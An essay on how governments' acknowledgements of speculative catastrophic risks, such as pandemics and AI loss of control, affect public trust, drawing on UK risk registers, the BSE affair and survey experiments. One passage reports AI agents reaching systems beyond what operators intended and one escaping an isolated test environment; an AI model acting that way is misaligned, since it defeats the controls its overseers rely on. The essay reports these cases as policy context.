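# How official acknowledgement of speculative technological risks affects public trust

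## What counts as official acknowledgement, and what trust means here

Governments sometimes tell the public that a catastrophe could happen when nobody can show that it is likely. An official acknowledgement is any public statement by a state body that a named catastrophe is possible. The catastrophe may be a pandemic from an unknown virus, a nationwide computer failure or, in recent years, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that escapes human control. Researchers disagree about the effects of such statements. Some expect candour to earn trust and help people prepare. Others expect it to cause alarm, meaning worry or protective behaviour out of proportion to the danger. Still others expect the public to ignore or mock the warning.

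Officials have little evidence when they decide whether to speak about a risk, and critics can later fault the government for either choice. If ministers speak and nothing happens, they seem to have frightened people for no reason, but if they keep quiet and the disaster happens or their private assessments become public, they seem to have hidden what they knew.

In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems evading human control. According to the House of Lords Library, he acknowledged the risk of "hype and scaremongering" but said it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, was similarly defensive about the 2023 edition of the UK's list of national risks, saying on the radio that it "isn't supposed to be alarmist", according to the BBC's *Future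 pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. Withholding information can also draw criticism. In June 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Adrian Ramsay pointed out that the government had released only part of a security assessment of biodiversity loss, and only after a campaign group made a freedom of information request.

### Five forms of acknowledgement

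Acknowledgements differ in how much they require of the public. An entry in a national risk register, a government's published list of serious risks, requires almost nothing. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), ministers wrote that the edition was not aimed at the general public. It is meant for emergency planners, businesses and academics, and most other people will hear of it from the news, if at all.

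A scientific assessment presents evidence for readers to weigh and leaves action to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written by independent experts and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the page *International AI safety report 2026* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Such a report counts as official acknowledgement only because governments commissioned the series it belongs to.

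When a minister makes a statement about a risk, the public has to decide whether to believe what the government says about the danger and about its own response. For example, in *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 2026 statement to Parliament, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AI could endanger public safety if its capabilities outran the means of controlling it.

Officials give precautionary advice when they ask people to act before any particular event is expected. On its Prepare website, the British government suggests writing important phone numbers on paper, checking smoke alarms every month and signing up for flood warnings. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), ministers promised a similar national campaign. These steps take little effort and help in many emergencies, so officials can recommend them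 without first persuading people that a particular disaster is coming.

People must act on an alert within minutes or hours. The UK's Emergency Alerts service sends specific instructions to mobile phones when there is a live or imminent risk to life. The authorities used it for an evacuation in Plymouth in February 2024. A government can send an alert only if it detects the danger in time, which is far from certain for a catastrophe that has never happened.

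Because of these differences, findings about one kind of acknowledgement may not apply to another. Research on how people respond to alerts, for example, is weak evidence about how they respond to risk registers. A needless evacuation takes up people's day and may make them less patient with the next order to leave, whereas a register entry for something that never happens requires nothing of ordinary citizens.

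### Speculative risk and low-probability risk

A speculative risk has no record of past cases from which to compute a frequency, so estimates of its likelihood rest on argument and partial evidence. People often confuse it with a low-probability risk, which experts judge unlikely and may have measured very well.

The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth may be tiny, but astronomers calculate it from observations of the asteroid's orbit and revise it as they observe more. Influenza pandemics have precedents, including those of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which allow a rough estimate of their frequency. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials put the chance of a severe pandemic at 5–25% over five years, so the risk is not remote either.

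Loss of control over AI has no such record. The House of Lords Library reviewed the subject for a debate in January 2026 and reported that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems would become a significant risk. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents reached real-world systems that their operators had not meant them to reach, and one broke out of an isolated test environment, as Narayan told Parliament. These incidents are evidence about capabilities and safeguards, but they do not show how often catastrophes would happen.

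Experts also do not agree that the probability is low. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in that survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a much wider range of estimates by named individuals, from below 0.01% for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

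In 2026, some people at the leading AI companies gave high estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, who put the risk above 10% within a decade, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Outside the AI industry, 33% of national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* expected AI to be operating irretrievably beyond human control within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing ten million or more people.

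These numbers are estimates, not measurements. The respondents had different outcomes in mind. Many also gave no time limit, so their estimates cannot be compared with a five-year figure for a pandemic. Still, the estimates vary enough that it is contested whether loss of control is "low-probability", and an official who uses that label takes a side. "Speculative" is safer, provided that listeners do not take it to mean "fanciful", because it describes the state of the evidence without implying how likely the outcome is.

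### Trust in competence, trust in integrity

Trust in an institution's competence is the belief that it knows what it is doing, and trust in its integrity is the belief that it is honest and acts in the public's interest. A person can hold either belief without the other, and a single statement can strengthen one and weaken the other.

In the foreword to the 2025 risk register, for example, Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, wrote that the Covid-19 pandemic and the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, had shown that the country was not as prepared as it should have been. After reading that, someone might well think the government more honest but the state less able to cope. A cynical reader might give the government less credit for honesty, since another party was in power at the time of both disasters. If a pollster then asked only "Do you trust the government?", the two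 changes could cancel out and the poll would show no effect. A flat assurance that everything is under control can have the opposite effects, making the government seem competent at first but dishonest if documents later reveal that officials had doubts.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be trust in the trustworthy, rather than more trust in general. On her view, if a government admits that it has no workable plan and confidence in its planning falls, the public has learned something true, and reassurance that raises confidence in the same government does harm. Surveys can measure how much people trust an institution, but finding out whether it deserves that trust requires examining the institution itself.

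### How a national risk register works

The UK government has published its risk register since 2008. It is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

A department or agency is responsible for each risk. Its officials first write a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible planning scenario that excludes highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will occur at least once, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks. For attacks, they consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They score the scenario's impact on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and public outrage, and combine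 the scores into one figure. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the work.

The UK government set out the scales in the 2025 edition. Each risk receives separate scores for likelihood and impact, and the indicators for impact include deaths and economic cost.

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
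| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

One of the entries added in 2026 shows how the scales are used. In the scenario, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and disrupts supply to a large population, and recovery takes months. Officials gave this a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The percentage is the likelihood of that severe scenario over two years, not of a lesser attack on a water company, and the death toll is an upper figure for planners. The Cabinet Office describes the whole register as "not intended to be a prediction of future events", a caveat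 that journalists can easily leave out of a headline.

The July 2026 update added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data centres and police systems, a general "digital resilience failure" and interference in the democratic process. Officials removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less. They also raised the impact score for the loss of drinking water to the highest level after further analysis of its effects on essential services.

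The register does not give AI its own score. Its scored entries are acute risks, discrete events that call for an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its entry on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, job losses and the possible design of biological weapons, but does not mention loss of control. In the 2026 guide, officials again list AI as a chronic risk and add that it makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

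In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. His answer, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not promise that it would, but pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include them. Neither the Cabinet Office's announcement of the July update nor the guide's account of the changes mentions loss of control, although by October ministers were naming it openly in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government thus acknowledged the danger elsewhere while apparently leaving it out of the July update.

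Part of the explanation is how the register selects and assesses risks. Asked about climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change* that the register deals with discrete emergencies likely to occur within two to five years. Guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence also requires a reasonable worst case to be based on information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Little such information exists for speculative risks.

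Officials and researchers have worked around that obstacle before. The British government scores a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", because other pandemics provide a model. In Australia, 64 experts applied the UK's method to five AI threats, including unreliable actions by AI agents, as The Strategist reported in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of its acute risks, arguing that AI could worsen accidents and cyber attacks. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that a government thinks a danger is unreal, though the public could understandably read it that way.

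### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised survey experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, show each group a different version of a statement and compare the answers. Because chance decided who read which version, a difference larger than sampling error would explain must come from the text. These experiments provide the best available evidence on wording, but participants read one text once and answer questions a few minutes later. An experiment can therefore show that admitting uncertainty lowers trust by a few points shortly after reading, but not what ten years of such admissions would do or what happens after newspapers and opposition politicians respond. People who tell a researcher that they will store water may also never do it.

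Before-and-after polls involve real statements and real publics, but other events in the interval may have changed the answers. Comparisons between polls are even less reliable if the samples or questions differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper gives several likely reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to come, the populations differed, the question had an extra qualification, people answered in bands instead of free numbers, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Nobody can now tell how much each contributed. Surveying the same people twice removes some of these problems, but without a comparison group it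 still cannot isolate the effect of what they heard.

Unlike surveys, histories of single cases can show what people and institutions actually did, what it cost, and how the public judged the warning years afterwards. But they cannot show what would have happened otherwise. When a warning led to thorough preparation and no disaster followed, the outcome is equally consistent with the preparation having worked and with it having been unnecessary. In this preparedness paradox, successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. Historians can reduce the doubt if they can compare places that prepared with places that faced the same danger but did not prepare.

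## The view that candour builds trust and resilience

Many specialists in risk communication want officials to acknowledge dangers early and admit what they do not know. The best-known advocates are Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, American consultants who have advised government agencies. Their allies include Lee Clarke and E. L. Quarantelli, sociologists who studied how people behave in fires, earthquakes and other emergencies.

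The case for candour depends on four claims: people rarely panic, they usually find out about a danger whether or not officials tell them, discovering that officials hid it damages trust more than hearing about it from them would have, and people who know of a danger can prepare for it.

The claims about discovery and trust amount to a simple comparison. Suppose announcing a danger reduces trust in a government by *c*, being caught concealing it reduces trust by *L*, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Candour then preserves more trust on average whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If being caught loses four times as much trust as disclosure, candour is the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds one in four. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real government, but the comparison is still useful because most studies bear on only one of them.

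### Fear without panic

Officials who withhold bad news often say they are preventing panic. Clarke's *Panic* (2002) cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern".

Disaster sociologists object that this reasoning confuses panic with fear. Clarke uses a dictionary definition of panic as excessive fear that leads to reckless attempts to reach safety. Most terrified people still queue for the exit. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Roughly 1,200 people had been in the main room. Survivors reported being frightened, but they lined up calmly at the side exits. The screaming and pushing began only when smoke and flames entered. Clarke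 concludes that panic probably caused none of the deaths and that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, told Clarke that he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies. Clarke admits that there are no statistics on how rare panic is, because nobody has done a full survey of disasters. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when several conditions coincide: they feel trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing, fleeing looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Aguirre's more recent *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (2025) reviews studies of emergency evacuations. The version on Encyclopedia.pub also states that panic flight is rare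 in disasters, and it treats other uses of the word "panic" separately.

Almost all of this evidence comes from people in physical danger. An entry in a risk register puts nobody in immediate danger, so it is even less likely to cause a stampede. The closest test of how people react to news of a catastrophe comes from Sweden, where a radio station once broadcast a fictitious bulletin about a nuclear accident that had sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Other media reported widespread panic within the hour. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes the survey that followed: fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and the researchers found nobody who had fled. These figures offer officials only limited reassurance, because most listeners did not believe the bulletin and might have reacted differently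 to a warning they did believe.

The research also leaves out reactions that do not involve running away. Quarantelli left financial panics to economists. A bank run can start without a closing escape route, because depositors who expect others to withdraw their money have good reason to withdraw first. The rarity of stampedes also does not rule out quieter forms of alarm. The sociologists' findings are therefore a good response to a minister's fear of chaos in the streets, but a much weaker response to the fear of months of needless anxiety.

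Sandman and Lanard argue that officials hope to warn people without frightening them, and that this cannot be done. Their *Fear of Fear* (2003) describes fear as a normal and useful response to a frightening situation, one that most people can bear. It suggests that people have a fairly constant level of fearfulness, so a new warning mostly redirects worry they already had. It also describes "panic panic", the state of officials who wrongly think the public is about to panic and respond by soothing or scolding it. Clarke and Chess (2008) developed a similar idea in *Elites and Panic*, partly from research on the anthrax letters of 2001, and wrote of elites who fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. They called their own argument "evocative, not definitive". The same is true of the idea of a constant level of fearfulness, which Sandman and Lanard introduce as a metaphor.

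Sandman also thinks that a frightening message can calm people. When listeners have mixed feelings, he argues, they tend to stress whichever side the speaker neglects, as if the two sides were on a seesaw. His main example in *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* (2003) is a US rule that made chemical plants work out their worst possible accident and describe it to their neighbours. When companies called the accident too unlikely to worry about, anxious neighbours dwelt on the deaths it would cause, but when companies dwelt on the deaths, the neighbours soon pointed out how unlikely it was.

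Sandman does not say how many meetings went each way, so this is a consultant's experience and not a measured effect. By his account, the calmer audiences decided that the company should stop wasting everybody's time with such scenarios. They may well have trusted the company more, but they had also come close to dismissing the risk, which is a problem for a government that wants its citizens to prepare.

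### Finding out anyway

Sandman argues that people in a crisis want information even if it is uncertain, and that if officials do not provide it, somebody less reliable will. He therefore rejects the standard advice never to speculate. Risk is by definition about what might happen, so an official who refuses to speculate cannot talk about risk at all. He recommends saying what is known and what is not, naming the most likely explanation and the worst one, and reporting any disagreement among experts. In commentary on Covid-19, he still told officials to "proclaim uncertainty" and not to over-reassure.

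This claim is strongest during an emergency, when millions of people are searching for news. Before an emergency, far fewer people are looking, and an official assessment of a speculative risk may go unread for decades. However, outside scientists publish their own estimates of such risks, so official silence hides the government's opinion but not the danger. That opinion can still emerge through leaks, freedom of information requests (as with the UK's biodiversity assessment) or a public inquiry.

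Officials can also mislead without telling a lie. During the Three Mile Island accident, the utility announced that the plant was "cooling according to design". When Sandman asked the public relations director months later how he could justify this, the director said that nuclear plants are designed to cool even after serious mistakes. The statement was literally true, but people came to understand the impression it was meant to give, and Sandman thinks it did irreparable damage to the company's credibility.

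Sandman accepts that each of the usual reasons for secrecy sometimes justifies withholding a particular fact. These reasons include that the information is unchecked, could help terrorists or could be misunderstood by the public. He proposes that officials keep a written log of every decision to be less than candid, with the reasons and any dissent. He thinks an official who cannot write down a reason that will look responsible in hindsight should reconsider.

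Sandman goes too far when he writes that it is difficult to think of any organisation that got into trouble for being too candid. Later that year, he and Lanard described one. The World Health Organization was accused of spreading unnecessary fear when it issued a global warning about SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, and Canadian officials attacked it for harming tourism when it advised travellers to avoid Toronto. Sandman and Lanard concede that there is "considerable merit" in officials' worry about such criticism, and that successful precautions can look just like unnecessary ones. They make the more modest and more plausible claim that failing to warn brings worse criticism.

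### How trust is lost

The best-known theory behind this argument is the psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, which states that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. If he is right, a government caught hiding a danger cannot quickly regain trust by behaving well, which makes *L* large.

In a study published in 1993, Slovic asked 103 American college students how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a local nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news affected their trust much more than good news did. The only good news with a strong effect was that local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down. The students seem to have given more weight to control over the managers than to evidence of the managers' good conduct.

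In those ratings, people were predicting their own feelings. The comparison is also uneven, since an accident is a definite event, while safe operation is mostly days on which nothing happens. Later researchers asked whether the result depended on what people already thought of the industry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But when people already dislike a technology, bad news may carry more weight because it confirms what they believed. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, which found evidence that people's initial trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

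The asymmetry appears in more than one country and for more than one technology, but its size probably varies between institutions. It also supports candour less directly than advocates of candour sometimes suggest. An admission that the country is unprepared for a disaster is itself bad news about the government, so by Slovic's principle it should also damage trust in a way that is hard to repair. The case for candour therefore needs evidence that people punish concealment more than they punish the admission, and its defenders usually cite the British scandal over BSE, or mad cow disease.

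### BSE: reassurance that failed

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. For the next ten years, nobody confirmed that anyone had caught it from meat, so the danger to humans was a speculative risk. Scientists could judge it only by comparing BSE with other diseases.

The government took the possibility seriously in private and in its regulations. In 1989 it banned from human food the tissues thought most likely to carry infection, such as brain and spinal cord. Ministers were far more confident in public. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the press. In February 1994 John Redwood, then Secretary of State for Wales, wrote that beef could be "safely eaten by anyone", including children and hospital patients. BBC News' *Ministers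 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" and later called that statement a mistake.

On 20 March 1996 Dorrell had to make a very different statement to Parliament. Government surveillance had identified ten cases of a previously unrecognised pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42 (Hansard, 1996). The government's independent advisory committee had concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. Dorrell added that there was still no scientific proof of a link, that the risk from eating beef was now likely to be extremely small, and that the chief medical officer would go on eating it. The new disease, variant CJD, eventually killed more than 170 people in the UK.

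Dorrell published the committee's advice on the day the committee agreed it and separated what was likely from what was proven, but this candour won him little credit. Harriet Harman, speaking for the opposition, told him that public confidence was "hanging by a thread", that ministers must stage no more photo-calls of themselves feeding beefburgers to their children, and that local education authorities had been taking beef off school menus while he was telling people it was safe. The exchange fits Sandman's advice that the first thing officials say about a danger should be the most discouraging. He argues that a source can survive announcing that matters are better than it feared, but loses much of its credibility the first time it has to say that they are worse.

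Another exchange that afternoon showed that the fault lay in what ministers had told the public. The MP Glenda Jackson asked whether earlier scientific advice had ruled out a link. Dorrell replied that it had not. Scientists had always recognised the possibility, he said, and the controls were there to guard against it. If so, ministers could have acknowledged the possibility in 1990 without contradicting their advisers, just by explaining the reason for their own precautions.

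The inquiry led by Lord Phillips reached much the same verdict in October 2000. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, it found that the government "did not lie to the public" and had believed the risk to be remote. It also found that ministers had been preoccupied with preventing alarm, and that their campaign of reassurance, which appeared intended to "sedate" the public, was a mistake. Phillips's report, as quoted by the later Infected Blood Inquiry, called the impression that humans could not catch BSE a "significant factor" in the public's feeling of betrayal in 1996. According to The Independent, Phillips also concluded that "uncertainty can justify action" and that an advisory committee should not water down its assessment of a risk for fear of alarming people.

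BSE is good evidence that sincere reassurance can look like deceit in hindsight. Phillips thought the officials believed what they were saying, but people still felt betrayed. The case is weaker evidence of how much trust candour would have saved, because people had died and some of the anger would have followed whatever ministers had said. An honest statement in 1990 might also have cut beef sales and put farmers out of business over a danger that, as far as anyone then knew, might not exist. BSE became famous because the feared event happened. When officials wrongly reassure the public about a catastrophe that never comes, there is usually no inquiry, so concealment comes to light less often than the best-known cases suggest.

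### Knowing and preparing

The last claim, that people who know of a danger can prepare for it, would support candour even if candour did not build trust. Sandman and Lanard advise officials to give frightened people something to do, because "action binds anxiety". They cite Jeff Engel, a state epidemiologist in North Carolina, who in 2003 called fear "appropriate" when discussing Eastern equine encephalitis, a rare mosquito-borne infection. The local Wal-Mart then sold out of insect repellent, which Sandman and Lanard saw as preparedness rather than panic.

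A sceptic could as easily call this response alarm, since the state had recorded only 12 or 13 human infections since 1964. But the repellent was cheap and also works against other mosquitoes, so an exaggerated response did little harm. The same people might have harmed themselves if the only precaution had been expensive or dangerous. Whether candour helps people prepare therefore depends a good deal on what they can do with the information, and an ordinary household can do almost nothing about some speculative risks.

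Sweden has tried this approach nationwide. In 2018 its civil contingencies agency posted a brochure, *If Crisis or War Comes*, to about 4.8 million households. It explained how to store food and water, keep warm without electricity, recognise warning signals and check whether a report is true. A longer edition followed in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Sweden's entry into NATO. The brochure pairs its warning about possible war with tasks that would also help in a power cut, much as Sandman and Lanard recommend.

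The brochure's effects are hard to establish because the agency sent it to everybody. Surveys can measure how many people opened it and how many of them keep water at home, but those people may have stored water anyway. Comparing survey answers from before 2018 and after 2024 doesn't isolate the brochure's effects either, because a pandemic and a nearby war came in between. If the agency had posted the brochure to some districts several months before others, researchers could have compared the two groups' worry, trust and household supplies. A government planning a similar campaign could stagger delivery this way at little extra cost.

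### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Candour about a speculative risk nearly always includes admitting uncertainty, and controlled experiments have tested how people respond to such admissions. In early work summarised in Decision Research's *Communicating Uncertainty*, Branden Johnson and Slovic showed people an agency's estimate that a substance added a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, together with a range within which the true figure might fall. Participants tended to think the range made the agency seem more honest, but some also thought it made the agency seem less competent. Some assumed that scientists who were unsure did not know their job or were serving their own interests.

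Telling people that a figure is uncertain only slightly reduces their trust in it and its source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as unemployment, immigration or global warming, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mostly when the researchers put the uncertainty in words, and a numerical range did little to reduce it.

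The kind of uncertainty matters as well as the wording. Reviewing earlier studies, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, note that error ranges do not seem to reduce credibility, whereas presenting uncertainty as a disagreement among scientists can. This is a problem for officials who have to describe speculative risks. They can put a margin of error on an unemployment rate, but when the likelihood of a catastrophe depends on argument, the honest description is often that experts disagree.

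Dries and colleagues then tested whether the effect depends on what people already believe. In September 2023 they asked 601 Americans how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read that the vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that there was no such link, with or without a statement that the evidence was uncertain. In January 2024 they repeated the design with 1,001 people, this time on whether hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States. They scored how well the evidence fitted each person's prior belief and asked how much the person trusted the information and its source.

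On average, admitting uncertainty made almost no difference to trust, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. When a message admitted uncertainty, people trusted it more if it contradicted their beliefs and less if it matched them. The published coefficients imply the following changes in trust, in standard deviations, when a message admits uncertainty.

| What participants rated | Evidence fits beliefs poorly (one standard deviation below average) | Average fit | Evidence fits beliefs well (one standard deviation above) |
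|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: the information | +0.31 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| Vaccines: its source | +0.34 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| Hurricanes: the information | +0.42 | +0.02 | −0.38 |
| Hurricanes: its source | +0.53 | +0.12 | −0.29 |

These effects are moderate by the usual standards of survey experiments. In the vaccine study, the pattern did not appear among people who read that there was a link to paralysis, perhaps because few of them held extreme views. In the larger hurricane study, it appeared whichever conclusion the evidence supported. Van der Bles and her colleagues had found no such dependence on prior beliefs. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that earlier work were not controversial enough to reveal it.

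If a minister says that a catastrophe is possible and adds that the evidence is incomplete, the minister should become more believable to people who doubted the danger and less believable to people who were already worried. A government that mainly wants sceptics to listen would therefore gain by admitting its doubts.

Candour can also increase trust while reducing compliance. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a vague, reassuring description of a new vaccine, and others read an open account of its advantages or its drawbacks. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing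 to take it, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

That result supports the advocates' claim that candour builds trust, but it also shows that they cannot promise cooperation. Openness is a real disadvantage for an official who needs people to accept a vaccine this month. It is less of a problem in a risk register, because an entry there gives people nothing to refuse.

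### When the unlikely thing happens

Most experiments end before participants learn whether the warning was right. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark, participants read an expert's forecast about a volcano, a flood or a forest fire and rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed. They then learned that the unlikely outcome had occurred and rated the expert again.

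In the first experiment, with 291 participants, an expert forecast whether lava would reach a certain distance. The expert called this "unlikely", gave the chance as 20%, or used both. Credibility fell in every version when the lava reached that distance, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. The wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far credibility fell, and for 22% of the variation in how correct people judged the forecast to have been. Putting "unlikely" first and the number in brackets did not help. Numbers again did better in the second experiment, with 243 participants, and a range of 10–30% did as well as a single figure. In the third, with 246, the width of the range made no difference.

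The researchers argue that "unlikely" focuses people on the event not happening, so the forecast seems wrong if it does happen, whereas "20%" keeps people aware of both outcomes. In related experiments, people often took "unlikely" to mean that the event would never happen. On this evidence, officials who call a possible catastrophe unlikely expose themselves to unnecessary blame.

The wording changed what people thought of the expert but had no overall effect on their stated willingness to order an evacuation or pay for insurance. A forecaster can also offer a figure such as 20% only if there is some basis for it. For a speculative risk, the choice may be between a vague word and a number that looks more exact than the evidence allows. If a number is given, a wide range would be more honest than a single figure.

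### Minutes and years

Critics of this research object that the studies are short and the stakes are low. Reading that an unemployment figure has a margin of error is very different from hearing a minister say that thousands might die. Even the volcano experiments cover a forecast, a disaster and its aftermath in one short online session.

The complaint about low stakes is only partly fair. Petersen and his colleagues asked about vaccination during a pandemic, a decision that most of their participants really faced, and openness still raised trust. The complaint about time is harder to answer, but the short duration may well make the case for candour look weaker than it is. Participants respond while the bad news or admission is fresh, and nobody in the control group later learns that the researchers were hiding something. The experiments therefore measure *c*, the trust lost through disclosure,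 but not *p*, the chance of discovery, or *L*, the trust lost if concealment is discovered. If disclosure loses little trust, as van der Bles and colleagues found, even a moderate chance of being caught is enough to make concealment the worse policy. BSE is better evidence of *L* than any questionnaire, because people were reacting over years to what ministers had actually told them about a real disease.

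This reply does not account for repeated statements, whose small losses of trust might add up. It also depends on the public being reasonably likely to discover what the government withheld. A government may keep its reputation by saying nothing if the danger never materialises, the documents stay closed and no outside expert is paying attention. The argument from trust then fails, and advocates of candour have to argue instead that people could have used the information or had a right to it.

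## The view that naming a danger spreads alarm

Officials who keep quiet about an unlikely catastrophe may sincerely believe that announcing the risk would do more harm than good. Their argument requires only that many people become more worried than the evidence warrants and that some of them then do something harmful. It does not depend on panic, which disaster sociologists have found to be rare.

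On this view, an accurate statement about a danger can spread alarm without anyone behaving stupidly. Suppose a minister announces that a certain catastrophe is possible but very unlikely, and that scientists are working on it. A listener pictures the catastrophe and forgets the odds. She also reasons that ministers dislike giving bad news, so this one must know more than was announced. When she tells her brother, she leaves out the scientists. He hears only that the government expects a disaster, and he stocks up on tinned food.

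### Why a remote danger can loom large

Paul Slovic, who proposed the asymmetry principle, also studied why people fear some hazards far more than others that kill as many. He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how familiar they were and whether people exposed themselves by choice. Two dimensions, dread and the unknown, accounted for most of the differences. Hazards score high on dread when they seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, as nuclear accidents do. They score high on the unknown dimension when they are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Jagiello and Hills (2018) note in *Bad News Has Wings* that people want stricter regulation of highly dreaded risks than of less dreaded ones that kill as many. A speculative catastrophe will usually score high on both dimensions.

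The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related habit, probability neglect, in which people focus on an outcome that arouses strong emotion and largely ignore its likelihood. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. If people react to a catastrophe as those participants reacted to the shock, telling them it is very unlikely will do little to calm them.

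Research on terrorism suggests that naming a danger does not always spread alarm. De Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2025), in *Underestimating terrorism threat*, cite experiments in which 6,315 people in Britain and the Netherlands focused strongly on how severe an attack would be but underestimated how likely one was. They argue that vague official alerts confuse people, who then fall back on the comforting belief that bad things happen to others. In the few studies they found, people were too pessimistic only when a danger seemed close and inevitable.

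The listener's suspicion that ministers must know something is harder to call a mistake. Suppose, in an invented example, that a government would issue a warning in 80% of cases where it had worrying private information and in 20% of cases where it had none. Someone who initially put the chance of such information at 10% should raise it to about 31% after hearing the warning. The form of an acknowledgement therefore matters, because a risk register published on schedule, whatever the news, gives readers much less reason to suspect a secret than an unexpected speech does.

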